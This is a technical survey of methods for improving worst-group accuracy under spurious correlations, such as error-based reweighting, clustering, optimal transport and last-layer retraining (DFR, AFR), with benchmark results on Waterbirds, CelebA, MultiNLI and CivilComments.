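Computing group weights for Waterbirds requires someone to record the background of every training image. Several methods avoid this by assuming that a network learns the shortcut first and then misclassifies the images where the shortcut fails. A network that had learned only the background would get exactly the 240 minority images wrong, so its errors would be as useful as group labels. The errors of real networks identify the minority images much less accurately.

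### Weights from a network's errors

The simplest method comes from Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*:

1. Train a network by ERM for $T$ epochs, stopping before it can fit every image.
2. Collect the training images that it misclassifies, called the error set.
3. Build a new training set that contains each image in the error set $k$ times and every other image once.
4. Train a second network on this set by ERM.

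On Waterbirds, the method worked best with $T$ between 40 and 60 epochs. Shorter or longer training gave less informative error sets.

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, train two networks side by side. Each step has three parts:

1. Update the first network with the loss $(1-p^q)/q$, where $p$ is the probability it gives to the correct label and $q$ is a constant between 0 and 1. The gradient is $p^q$ times that of cross-entropy, so examples that the network already gets right count more. This strengthens its early reliance on the shortcut.
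2. Give each example the weight $L_B/(L_B+L_D)$, where $L_B$ and $L_D$ are its cross-entropy losses under the first and second networks.
3. Update the second network with the weighted cross-entropy loss.

Suppose the second network has a loss of 0.7 on each of two images, while the first has a loss of 0.05 on one and 2.3 on the other. The images get weights of 0.07 and 0.77, so the one that contradicts the shortcut counts about 11 times as much.

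On coloured digits in which colour matched the label in 99.5% of training examples, Learning from Failure raised accuracy on balanced test data from 35.3% to 63.4%. Liu and colleagues compared both methods on the usual benchmarks, choosing all settings by worst-group validation accuracy. The table gives worst-group test accuracies in per cent:

| Dataset | ERM | Learning from Failure | Just Train Twice | Group DRO |
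|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 | 78.0 | 86.7 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.2 | 77.2 | 81.1 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 67.9 | 70.2 | 72.6 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 57.4 | 58.8 | 69.3 | 69.9 |

Just Train Twice closes much of the gap to group DRO, even though most of its error set comes from majority groups. The recall and group shares that Liu and colleagues report imply an error set of about 257 images on Waterbirds. Of the minority images, it contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land but only about 68 of the 184 landbirds on water. About 136 images, more than half the set, showed waterbirds on water, a majority group. On CelebA, about three quarters of the error set were blond women, also a majority group.

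Liu and colleagues suspect that these images are there because their classes are rare. Removing the waterbirds on water from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, so these images also contribute to the result. But when they replaced every image in the error set with a random one from the same group, accuracy hardly changed (86.0%). Accuracy depended on how many images came from each group, so the method seems to act as a rough mixture of class and group weights.

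Class weights alone might achieve much of this. In the large search by Idrissi and colleagues, class upsampling scored within two points of these Just Train Twice results on every dataset except MultiNLI, although the two studies tuned differently.

Updating the error set during training can lower worst-group accuracy. When Liu and colleagues recomputed the set from the second network's errors, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 77.1% with updates every 10 epochs, 72.1% with updates every 20, and 88.6% with updates every 50. A likely reason is that minority images leave the error set as soon as the network fits them.

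### Clusters in the first epochs

Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, use the network's outputs instead of its errors. Their method, SPARE, works as follows:

1. Train a network by ERM for one or two epochs.
2. Within each class, cluster the examples by the network's outputs. A standard measure of how well the clusters separate determines their number.
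3. Draw each example with probability proportional to $1/|V|^r$, where $|V|$ is the size of its cluster, and train on the resulting batches.

With $r=1$, every cluster in a class supplies the same number of examples on average. Yang and colleagues use $r=2$ or 3 when the clusters overlap more, and $r=3$ on Waterbirds. At $r=3$, a cluster one third the size of another supplies nine times as many examples. This goes well beyond balancing the clusters, perhaps to make up for minority images assigned to the wrong cluster.

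SPARE reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.6% on Waterbirds and 90.3% on CelebA, slightly above group DRO's 89.9% and 88.9% in the same comparison. Yang and colleagues attribute its lead over Just Train Twice partly to better groups. On Waterbirds, Just Train Twice scored 83.1% with its own error set and 86.2% with SPARE's clusters. SPARE's sampling raised this to 91.6%, so most of the improvement came from how SPARE used the groups.

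The clusters seem to follow the spurious feature more closely than the groups from Just Train Twice do. On CelebA, the clusters corresponded mainly to gender, the spurious feature, while the Just Train Twice groups corresponded mainly to hair colour, the label. This is consistent with the large share of blond women in the Just Train Twice error set.

### Three methods from 2026

*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) computes weights without first training a network on the task. It uses validation images with known groups to build a reference set that favours the minority. For Waterbirds, this set contains only waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. Optimal transport then moves the training distribution onto the reference distribution while minimising the average squared distance between the pretrained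 features of the paired images.

Moves between classes aren't allowed. Otherwise, a waterbird on water could match a landbird on water because of the shared background. The solution also gives each training image a number $f_i$, which measures how much the total cost would rise if that image had more weight. Images that resemble the reference set have low values and get large weights:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{-f_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-f_j/\tau}}$$

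The constant $\tau$ controls how unequal the weights are. On Waterbirds, the mean weight was 6.3 times uniform for landbirds on water and 10.2 times uniform for waterbirds on land. Exact group balancing would use 6.5 and 21.4, so the second group gets about half its balanced weight. The weights also vary within groups. For example, a waterbird in front of both land and water gets more weight than one on open water. A single weighted training run reached 90.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 90.4% on CelebA.

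In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) select a small training set instead of weighting the full one. They first train a network to learn the shortcut, with extra weight on the examples it already fits well. They then freeze it and add the logarithm of its output probabilities to the output scores of a second network, which leaves the second network to learn what the first doesn't capture. Each example gets a difficulty score from each network, equal to its average loss over training, which is a proxy for how much the network must memorise it.

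The selection first takes examples that were hard for the shortcut network. It fills any remaining places with examples that were easy for that network, spread across levels of difficulty for the second network. Ordinary training with class weights on the selected 10% of Waterbirds reached 91.9% worst-group accuracy, up from 81.2% on the full data. A random group-balanced subset of the same size reached 92.7%, so on this dataset the difficulty scores substituted for group labels but did not improve on them. On coloured digits, the selected subset did better than the group-balanced one (83.4% against 71.7%), though results for the group-balanced subset varied widely between runs.

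*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, August 2026) looks for minority images after the network has fitted all the training data. The method blurs each training image and flags those whose predicted class changes. Retraining with equal sampling from flagged and unflagged images in each class raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using true group labels. These figures come from one dataset and one random seed, and the paper did not test other blur strengths.

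The blur flagged about 70% of the images in each minority group, but only 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. The majority groups are so large that they still accounted for 293 of the 462 flagged images. Kumar argues that the network has memorised the minority images and that memorised predictions are fragile. However, blur removes fine details of the bird while preserving the broad colours of the background, so a changed prediction could mean that the network had been using the bird.

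### When errors do not identify the minority

Errors reveal the minority only if the shortcut is sufficiently easier to learn than the core feature. Fazla and Hashemi prove a condition for this in a model of very wide networks, and Yang and colleagues' formulas for early training lead to the same one. Let $c$ and $s$ be the strengths of the core and spurious features, and let $\lambda$ again be the minority's share. With equally large classes, the margins initially grow in proportion to

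$$c+s(1-2\lambda)\ \text{ (majority)}, \qquad c-s(1-2\lambda)\ \text{ (minority)}$$

The minority is misclassified on average only if $s(1-2\lambda)>c$. With a 5% minority and $c=1$, the growth rates are:

| Spurious strength | Majority | Minority | Is the minority misclassified early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 | −0.8 | Yes |
| 1 | 1.9 | 0.1 | No |
| 0.5 | 1.45 | 0.55 | No |

In the last two rows, the spurious feature still influences the predictions, but an error set would miss most of the minority group. Clustering could still work, because the model's outputs differ between the two groups even when it classifies both correctly. But this difference must be larger than the noise, and Yang and colleagues say that early separation requires a stronger spurious feature.

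Nam and colleagues found that losses don't separate the groups when the shortcut is no easier to learn than the intended feature. They trained networks on coloured digits in which colour and digit agreed 99% of the time. When the task was to recognise the digit, accuracy on balanced data was 50.3%, compared with 96.4% after training on balanced data. When the task was to recognise the colour, the correlation with the digit barely reduced accuracy, and losses were almost the same whether or not colour and digit agreed.

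Missing the minority does little harm in that second case. It does more harm when a network learns both features together and uses both, as in the staircase experiments of Qiu and colleagues. MultiNLI may be a natural example of a weak signal. Its worst group made up 1.0% of the training data and only 2.2% of the error set, and Just Train Twice recovered less than half of the gap between ERM and group DRO.

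Mislabelled examples cause a different problem, because a network that uses the background can't distinguish a landbird on land labelled "waterbird" from a minority example. If 10% of the Waterbirds labels were flipped at random, a background-only rule would misclassify about 216 correctly labelled minority images and 456 mislabelled majority images. Two thirds of the error set would be mislabelled, so upweighting it would mostly teach the network wrong labels.

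Jo and colleagues tested this by flipping training labels. The table gives worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds in per cent:

| Method | No added noise | 10% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6 | 72.9 | 52.2 |
| Loss-based weights for the last layer | 88.3 | 58.7 | 52.9 |
| Last-layer method with label correction | 91.0 | 82.4 | 68.9 |
| Optimal-transport weights | 90.9 | 89.4 | 85.3 |

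Optimal transport works better with wrong labels because a mislabelled landbird on land still looks different from the waterbirds on land in the reference set. However, the reference set has correct labels, which the other methods may use less. Group DRO also failed even though it had group labels, so wrong labels do not only harm group inference.

The same problem may affect natural photographs. Yang and colleagues found that green leaves were associated with insects in nine broad classes from ImageNet. Just Train Twice lowered accuracy on insects without a green-leaf background from 91.7% to 75.0%, though it improved accuracy on the corresponding frogs. Yang and colleagues suspect that many misclassified images are outliers or have wrong labels, but they didn't measure how many.

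Even with correct class labels, errors in the inferred groups weaken balancing. Stromberg and colleagues prove that, for a linear model with unlimited data, random errors in the background labels reduce the worst-group accuracy of upweighting and subsampling equally. When half of these labels are wrong, both methods do no better than ERM. With a 5% minority and 10% of the background labels wrong, their formula implies that subsampling raises the minority's share to 16%, compared with 50% with correct labels.

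### The group labels that remain

Most of these methods still use group labels for a validation set. The next table shows what they use them for, with worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds in per cent:

| Method | Use of validation group labels | ERM | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | Choosing $T$, $k$ and the training settings | 72.6 | 86.7 |
| Learning from Failure | Choosing the training settings | 72.6 | 78.0 |
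| SPARE | Choosing when to cluster | 62.6 | 91.6 |
| Optimal-transport weights | Computing the weights | 62.6 | 90.9 |
| Memorisation-guided selection | None reported | 81.2 | 91.9 |
| Blur | None | 57.3 | 80.8 |

The ERM baselines differ by 24 points, so the last column can't rank the methods.

Group labels in the validation set can account for the whole benefit of these methods. When Liu and colleagues chose settings by average rather than worst-group validation accuracy, Just Train Twice's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Learning from Failure fell to 44.1% on Waterbirds and 24.4% on CelebA. On both datasets, both methods then did worse than ERM tuned for worst-group accuracy.

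The validation set can be small. For Just Train Twice, 119 labelled images were enough on Waterbirds, but with half as many, worst-group accuracy dropped to 76.0%. A random sample of that smaller size would contain only about seven waterbirds on land. The larger difficulty is that someone must know what the shortcut is before they can label it.

SPARE depends less on these labels because it needs to search only the first few epochs. On the ImageNet photographs, Yang and colleagues had no group labels at first and found the leaf shortcut by inspecting the clusters. But on the benchmarks, they chose which layer's outputs to cluster by comparing worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels.

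### Better accuracy or different features

The results above mostly concern accuracy, which can't show whether the features changed. Yang and colleagues also present heat maps of the pixels that most affect a prediction. In their Waterbirds and CelebA examples, training with SPARE shifts attention from the spurious feature towards the core one. But a change in the final layer alone could produce the same maps.

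Fazla and Hashemi compared their difficulty scores with those from networks trained on birds without backgrounds. For the 100 images with the highest core-feature scores, the two sets of scores were very similar (cosine similarity 0.92). This supports their claim to have measured the difficulty of the bird separately from that of the background, but it doesn't show which features a network learns from the selected images.

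## What does rebalancing only the last layer achieve?

Rebalancing only the last layer of a trained network can raise worst-group accuracy about as much as training the whole network with group DRO. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) showed this with deep feature reweighting (DFR) in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They concluded that ordinary training already produces good core features, and that the shortcut comes from the weight the last layer gives to spurious features.

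### Deep feature reweighting step by step

1. Train a network by ERM on the full training set, without group weights.
2. Remove the last layer and run the held-out images through the rest of the network. A ResNet-50 turns each image into 2,048 numbers. Rescale each of these features to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
3. Keep all held-out examples of the smallest group and a random sample of equal size from every other group.
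4. Fit a new linear layer to this balanced set by logistic regression. Add an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the parameters and sets many of them to exactly zero.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for ten random samples and average the resulting parameters.

On the benchmarks, Kirichenko and colleagues use the validation set as the held-out data. They choose the strength of the penalty using half of it, then refit the layer on all of it. The smallest validation groups in Waterbirds have 133 images, so each fit, balanced across the four groups, uses 532 images for 2,048 features. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds drops from 92.9% to 87.7%.

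The table gives test accuracies in per cent. The group DRO figures come from earlier work:

| Dataset | ERM, worst group | DFR, worst group | Group DRO, worst group | ERM, average | DFR, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

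This comparison favours DFR because it fits the last layer to validation images that group DRO uses only to choose settings. When Kirichenko and colleagues instead fitted the layer to a balanced subset of the training data, worst-group accuracy was 90.2% on Waterbirds, 80.7% on CelebA, 71.5% on MultiNLI and 58.0% on CivilComments.

They attribute the drop to the first stage of training, in which the network fits the minority images in the training set, so that the features of these images differ from those of new minority images. To test this, they left the minority groups out of the first stage and used them only to fit the last layer. Worst-group accuracy was then 89.9% on Waterbirds, 89.0% on CelebA, 73.0% on MultiNLI and 66.5% on CivilComments. This version uses the same data as group DRO and roughly matches it on the two image datasets.

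The balancing method matters even for a single layer. On the CelebA validation set, drawing from each group equally often gave 67.7%, while DFR, which subsamples, gave 88.3%. DFR also uses the penalty and averages several fits, but it still reached 86.0% without the penalty and about 85% with a single fit, so subsampling seems to account for most of the difference.

### What the network had already learned

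The networks trained without minority groups had worst-group accuracies of 31.9% on Waterbirds and 21.7% on CelebA. Retraining the last layer raised both to about 90%, so the networks' features must have contained much of the information needed to classify the minority groups.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested networks on images of birds against a plain grey background. A network trained on ordinary Waterbirds images scored 73.8% on the worst group of normal test images and 93.7% on the grey-background ones. One trained without minority groups scored 38.4% and 94.0%. A network trained only on grey-background images scored 95.5% on them, only slightly better than the other two.

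They also found that a network's score for a whole image is close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. This supports the earlier description of the last layer as adding a shape score and a background score.

How much of this knowledge came from training on the task itself is a separate question. The image networks started from parameters pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The next table gives DFR's worst-group accuracy with different feature extractors:

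| Feature extractor | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, then trained on the task | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| Pretrained only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| Trained on the task only | 53.9% | 85.0% |

On Waterbirds, the features for recognising birds come mostly from pretraining. CelebA is better evidence for the claim about ordinary training because it has far more images, and a network trained on it from scratch went from 39.8% to 85.0% when DFR replaced its last layer.

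The quality of the features also depends on how strong the spurious correlation is. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small network from random parameters on coloured digits in five classes. When colour matched the class in 95% of the training images, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 40.8% to 91.6%, close to the 94.5% of a network trained without the correlation. When colour always matched, DFR raised it from 0% to only 77.3%, so the correlation had impaired the features as well as the last layer.

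A high score after retraining doesn't prove that the network learned the core feature from the task. In another experiment, each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half and a harder object to recognise in its bottom half. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on the digits alone and then fitted a last layer to recognise the objects. The resulting networks were correct 92.1% of the time for coats and dresses, and 61.4% of the time for cars and trucks. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of training images, ordinary training on the complete images gave better features than training on the digits alone. When the digit always matched, the two kinds of training gave about equally good features for both pairs of objects.

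A new last layer can also fall well short of retraining the whole network. An ordinary ImageNet network classified images with conflicting shape and texture by their shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on them gave 81.4%. (A 2026 reproducibility study also found cases in which DFR failed, and other researchers use DFR to compare the features of differently trained networks.)

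### Collapsed features and maximum margins

*Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) reports a "free lunch" in which retraining the last layer helps even on data with the same group imbalance as the data used to train the network. The experiment used 95% of the data to train a network and the other 5% to retrain its last layer, with balanced classes in both stages. Worst-group accuracy improved substantially on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments compared with using all the data for ERM. This improvement would be unexpected if DFR worked by removing the spurious correlation from the data used to fit the last layer.

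Hill and colleagues first suspected a combination of two effects. During long training, the features of all examples in a class can converge to the class average, which is called neural collapse. Majority examples dominate that average, so the last layer could learn a biased boundary. Features of held-out examples don't collapse like this, so retraining on them might produce a maximum-margin classifier that relies less on the spurious feature.

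To look for collapse, they compared the variation within classes, $\Sigma_W$, with the variation between class averages, $\Sigma_B$:

$$\mathcal{NC}_1 = \frac{1}{K}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_W\,\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\big)$$

Here $K$ is the number of classes, $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal entries, and $\dagger$ marks a generalised inverse. The measure goes to zero as the features collapse. Calculating it exactly for a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds would take about 150 gigabytes of memory, so Hill and colleagues estimated it with random vectors, which took about 2 megabytes.

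On all four benchmarks, the measure of neural collapse fell in the first few epochs and then stayed roughly constant, even when training ran for more than three times the usual number of steps. Its values on training and held-out data differed by less than a factor of ten. Neural collapse is therefore unlikely to explain why retraining the last layer helps in standard experiments.

The experiments did not confirm the maximum-margin part of the explanation either. Hill and colleagues retrained the last layer without regularisation and compared its direction with that of the exact maximum-margin classifier for the same features. After ten times the usual number of steps, the two directions were still far apart. This is consistent with the slow, logarithmic convergence that the theory predicts.

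This measurement also matters for the theory of weighting, because a last layer on frozen features is a linear classifier, and the maximum-margin results are most exact for linear classifiers. If even this layer stays far from its limit in a retraining run of normal length, those results are of little use for predicting how weights or group balance affect the run.

Hill and colleagues also checked whether groups with larger minimum margins on the held-out data had higher test accuracy. The correlations ranged from −0.14 to 0.53 across the benchmarks. These estimates are rough because they come from only three random seeds, but they give little support to the margin explanation.

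### Better balance in the held-out data

Hill and colleagues then set the ratio of minority-group to majority-group examples to 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 1, separately for the first stage and for retraining. They kept the classes balanced and the amount of data in each stage constant. For a fair comparison, they also trained the ERM networks on the examples reserved for retraining the other networks.

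Retraining the last layer clearly improved worst-group accuracy only when the held-out data had a higher ratio than the training data, and lowered it when the ratio was lower. The results were similar for a ResNet-50 and a small transformer on the image datasets.

Retraining the last layer at a given ratio gave about the same worst-group accuracy as training the whole network at that ratio. The average correlation between the two accuracies was above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments, but only about 0.75 on CelebA and 0.8 on MultiNLI. Where the match is close, balancing the data for the whole network seems to add little beyond balancing it for the last layer.

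On the benchmarks with their original group ratios, retraining the last layer on held-out data with the same group ratio and no class balancing also either lowered worst-group accuracy or left it within one standard deviation of ERM.

### How balancing classes can balance groups

The experiments with the apparent free lunch balanced classes, and this can also make the groups more equal. The group counts show by how much:

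| Data | Smallest group's share | After class balancing | With equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, training | 1.2% | 2.5% | 25% |
| Waterbirds, validation | 11.1% | 25% | 25% |
| CelebA, training | 0.9% | 2.9% | 25% |
| CivilComments, training | 4.7% | 18.9% | 25% |
| MultiNLI, training | 0.7% | 0.7% | 16.7% |

The groups in the Waterbirds validation set are already balanced within each class, so balancing the classes balances the groups too. According to Hill and colleagues, the earlier class-balanced retraining succeeded on Waterbirds because it used half of this set. This explanation can't account for a gain when both parts of the data are equally imbalanced, as *Towards Last-layer Retraining* describes them.

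Hill and colleagues point to a weak baseline on CelebA and CivilComments, where the first stage used class upsampling. Training a whole network this way on these datasets can make worst-group accuracy collapse. Retraining only the last layer avoids most of this damage because it leaves the features unchanged. On CelebA, it brought a badly performing upweighted network to within one standard deviation of the best class-balanced network. In three combinations of balancing methods on CelebA and CivilComments, retraining did better than every ERM network by at least one standard deviation. Group balance may therefore not fully explain the gains from retraining.

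### Automatic feature reweighting

Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, go beyond class balancing without using group labels to fit the network. Their method, automatic feature reweighting (AFR), trains a network by ERM on 80% of the training data until it fits them. It then retrains the last layer on the other 20%, giving each held-out example the weight

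$$\mu_i = \frac{\beta_{y_i}\,e^{-\gamma\hat p_i}}{\sum_j \beta_{y_j}\,e^{-\gamma\hat p_j}}$$

Here $\hat p_i$ is the probability the first network assigns to the correct label, and $\beta_y$ is one over the number of held-out examples in class $y$. The constant $\gamma$ controls how strongly the method favours examples the network gets wrong. With $\gamma=0$, the weights only balance the classes.

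Suppose a network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 for a landbird on land and 0.1 for a landbird on water. At $\gamma=4.4$, the bird on water gets 34 times the weight of the bird on land. On Waterbirds, this value of $\gamma$ gave the four groups 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the total weight, whereas the smallest share in the unweighted data was about 1%.

AFR needs examples that the network hasn't seen, because a fully trained network makes hardly any errors on its own training images. On held-out images, the network still makes more mistakes on the minority, so AFR, unlike Just Train Twice, doesn't need to stop training the first network early.

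A fifth of the Waterbirds training set contains only about 11 waterbirds on land, and the last layer could easily overfit them. AFR therefore starts from the original last layer $\hat\phi$ and penalises changes to it:

$$\sum_i \mu_i\,\ell_i(\phi) + \lambda\,\|\phi-\hat\phi\|^2$$

Here $\ell_i(\phi)$ is the loss on example $i$ with last layer $\phi$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Retraining takes less than a minute once the features are stored. The method still uses group labels on a validation set to choose its settings. Weights based on errors will also be larger for mislabelled examples.

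### The best weights for a small held-out set

In *Thumb on the Scale*, Stromberg and colleagues derived their larger class weights for last-layer retraining, where the held-out set is often small. They assume squared loss and normally distributed features. Let $\pi_r$ and $\pi_c$ be the shares of the rare and common classes, and let $\delta=d/n$ be the number of features per example. The weight on the rare class that gives both classes the same test error is

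$$\rho = \frac{\pi_c}{\pi_r} + \left(\frac{\pi_c}{\pi_r}-1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi_r-\delta}$$

With $n_r$ rare and $n_c$ common examples, this simplifies to

$$\rho = \frac{n_c-d/2}{n_r-d/2}$$

The simpler form shows why inverse-frequency weighting isn't enough. A linear fit with many features can partly memorise its training examples, so its errors on them are smaller than on new examples. Only the remaining errors affect where the boundary falls. At the best weight, memorisation reduces each class's influence as much as removing $d/2$ examples would. That is a much larger fraction of the rare class, which therefore needs more weight than inverse frequency gives it.

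The next table applies the formulas to 100 rare and 900 common examples, for which the usual weight is 9. Each class centre lies two standard deviations from the midpoint between them. The errors are on new examples and are the same for both classes:

| Features | Best weight | Error with best weight | Error with subsampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11.7 | 3.4% | 4.6% |
| 100 | 17 | 5.0% | 9.1% |
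| 150 | 33 | 7.3% | 17.9% |

With 200 or more features, no finite weight makes the errors equal, and the rare class always has the higher error. Subsampling also equalises the errors in the table, but it leaves only 200 examples to fit the same number of features.

Stromberg and colleagues tested the formula by retraining the last layer of a ResNet-34 on as few as 20 images. For $d$ they used an effective dimension, the number of feature combinations needed to capture 99% of the variance. This was three for recognising straight hair on CelebA and two for telling planes from trucks. For 20 images of planes and trucks, with 9% planes, the formula gives a weight of about 21 instead of 10. The larger weights made accuracy more equal across classes when images were scarce, although samples of 20 contained only one or two planes and the results were noisy. The effective dimension is also a rule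 of thumb, and these experiments balanced classes, not groups.

Holstege and colleagues' formula for regression seems to lead to the opposite recommendation when there are many features, but it minimises average loss on the test population. The formula in *Thumb on the Scale* instead minimises the error of the worse class, even if this increases the other class's error.

Weighting groups equally can also reduce worst-group accuracy. On MultiNLI, Hill and colleagues found that it fell as the minority-to-majority ratio approached 1. They cite other work showing that models do best on this dataset when the majority groups remain over-represented.

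## Do reweighted networks learn different features?

Izmailov and colleagues tested whether balancing improves a network's features or only its last layer. They trained networks by ERM, upsampling and group DRO, then replaced each network's last layer with one fitted to group-balanced held-out data. If group DRO had produced a better representation of the core feature, its lead over ERM should have remained after this change. Most of the lead disappeared, and no balanced network was more than 1.7 percentage points better than the ERM network on any dataset.

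### The refitting comparison

The comparison covers the four usual benchmarks as well as FMOW and the chest X-ray collection. FMOW consists of satellite photographs of 62 kinds of building or land use, and its groups are regions of the world. In the chest X-rays, the spurious feature is a chest drain. All the networks started from pretrained parameters. Izmailov and colleagues tuned group DRO for worst-group accuracy but didn't do this for ERM or upsampling, which gave group DRO an advantage.

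Each cell gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent with the network's own last layer, followed by the accuracy after refitting:

| Dataset | ERM | Group upsampling | Group DRO | Group DRO, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 68.9 / 91.1 | 67.7 / 91.3 | 68.5 / 88.2 | 90.7 / 89.9 |
| CelebA | 44.0 / 89.4 | 49.1 / 85.4 | 66.3 / 90.4 | 90.6 / 91.1 |
| FMOW | 31.4 / 41.6 | 31.2 / 41.1 | 30.2 / 40.3 | 33.1 / 42.5 |
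| MultiNLI | 67.5 / 72.6 | 62.0 / 71.6 | 70.1 / 71.8 | 73.5 / 73.3 |
| CivilComments | 61.0 / 78.8 | 73.5 / 79.3 | 70.6 / 80.2 | 80.4 / 77.3 |

On CelebA, early-stopped group DRO was 46.6 points ahead of ERM with the original last layers and 1.7 points ahead with the new ones. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, it fell slightly behind ERM.

The X-ray training images have no labels for drains, so Izmailov and colleagues could compare ERM only with class upsampling. They measured the chance that the classifier ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one. In the worst group, refitting raised this from 68.8% to 71.6% for ERM and from 71.3% to 72.5% for class upsampling.

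The X-ray and FMOW datasets provide weaker evidence about shortcuts than the others. No healthy patient in the X-ray data has a drain, so relying on drains doesn't necessarily hurt accuracy in any group. On FMOW, the aim is to do well in rare regions, not to ignore the region. Refitting also helps on FMOW for a reason unrelated to shortcuts, since the held-out images are as recent as the test images and the training images are older.

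Refitting the last layer hardly improved the best group DRO networks, except on FMOW, so their last layers were probably already close to optimal. Group DRO networks that trained for longer lost much of their accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA, and refitting restored most of it. The late decline that early stopping prevents therefore seems to happen mainly in the last layer. But on CelebA, networks trained with group upsampling reached 89.8% after refitting if they were stopped early and only 85.4% if they weren't, so earlier layers are affected too.

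Balancing the training images also made little difference to how well a network recognises the birds themselves. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which the background doesn't predict the label. Its worst-group accuracy on ordinary test images was 91.9%, 18 points above that of a network trained on the usual version. On birds against a plain grey background, it scored 94.7%, only one point better than the other network.

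### What equal accuracy leaves open

Izmailov and colleagues conclude that group DRO works mainly by learning a better last layer. Their results show the slightly weaker claim that a better last layer is enough to match group DRO. If the score is $a\cdot\text{shape}(x) + b\cdot\text{background}(x)$, as in the earlier example, group DRO could halve the background's influence by halving $b$ or by changing the earlier layers to halve $\text{background}(x)$. DFR rescales every feature to the same spread before fitting the new layer, so it would give the same accuracy in both cases. *BiasFlow* (2026) points out that reweighting and group losses can change the entire network, and that high worst-group accuracy doesn't guarantee that the features have become independent of the spurious one.

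Small differences in the features could also go undetected. On CivilComments, refitting the last layer lowered the accuracy of early-stopped group DRO from 80.4% to 77.3%. The original last layer was also linear and used the same features, so the new layer was at least three points short of the best possible one. This shortfall is larger than any advantage over ERM that the comparison found. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that DFR need not find the best linear layer.

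A linear layer can also use only the information that remains at the end of the network. Before its last layer, a ResNet averages each feature over all positions in the image, which mixes bird and background. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) replaces this average with a trainable attention step that gives some positions more weight than others. Core and spurious features are easier to separate while they are still tied to positions than after averaging, and the method often did better than the strongest methods that use group labels. Networks may therefore contain more usable information about the core feature than DFR can extract.

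### Is the spurious feature still there?

Refitting a layer to predict the label measures only the core feature. Izmailov and colleagues also fitted a layer to predict the spurious feature, the background, from a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds by ERM. Its worst-group accuracy was about 91%, so the same network can support accurate classifiers for both birds and backgrounds.

Training on the task had no consistent effect on this information. In many networks, gender became harder to extract during training on CelebA, but on MultiNLI, accuracy at detecting negation words rose from 69.9% to 83.6% in a standard BERT. Increasing weight decay from 0 to 3 raised negation accuracy further, to 94.4%, while refitted accuracy on the actual task fell from 73.8% to 66.0%. These measurements are all for ERM. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) also examined ERM, using photographs of people, and found that the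 features clustered by attributes such as age or having a beard, even though training hadn't used those labels.

The clearest measurements for robust training come from language models. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) examined methods that, much like Learning from Failure, train one model to capture a bias and use it to give harder examples more influence on a second model's training. The biases included negation words and word overlap between two sentences. On two inference datasets and one fact-checking dataset, methods that made the predictions more robust also made the bias easier to extract from the features.

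A network may need an accurate background feature to make an unbiased prediction. If one feature responds to shape plus background and another to background alone, subtracting the second from the first gives a score that depends only on shape. The study doesn't establish that this happened, and it didn't test group DRO, but it does show that robust predictions aren't evidence that a network has discarded the shortcut.

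The evidence about group DRO is more visual. In *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) plotted the features of Waterbirds networks with t-SNE, which arranges points in a plane so that close neighbours stay close. ERM features clustered mainly by background. With group DRO, features for the same kind of bird still separated by background, though less clearly. t-SNE plots distort larger distances and don't measure how much information remains, but this plot is consistent with the theoretical result that balancing late in training need not remove the units that detect the spurious feature.

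### Architecture, pretraining and training length

The choice of pretrained network affected the core features more than the choice of training objective. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 networks each on Waterbirds and CelebA, and 40 each on FMOW and the X-rays. On every dataset except the X-rays, worst-group accuracy after refitting rose roughly linearly with average accuracy. Convolutional networks and transformers followed the same trend.

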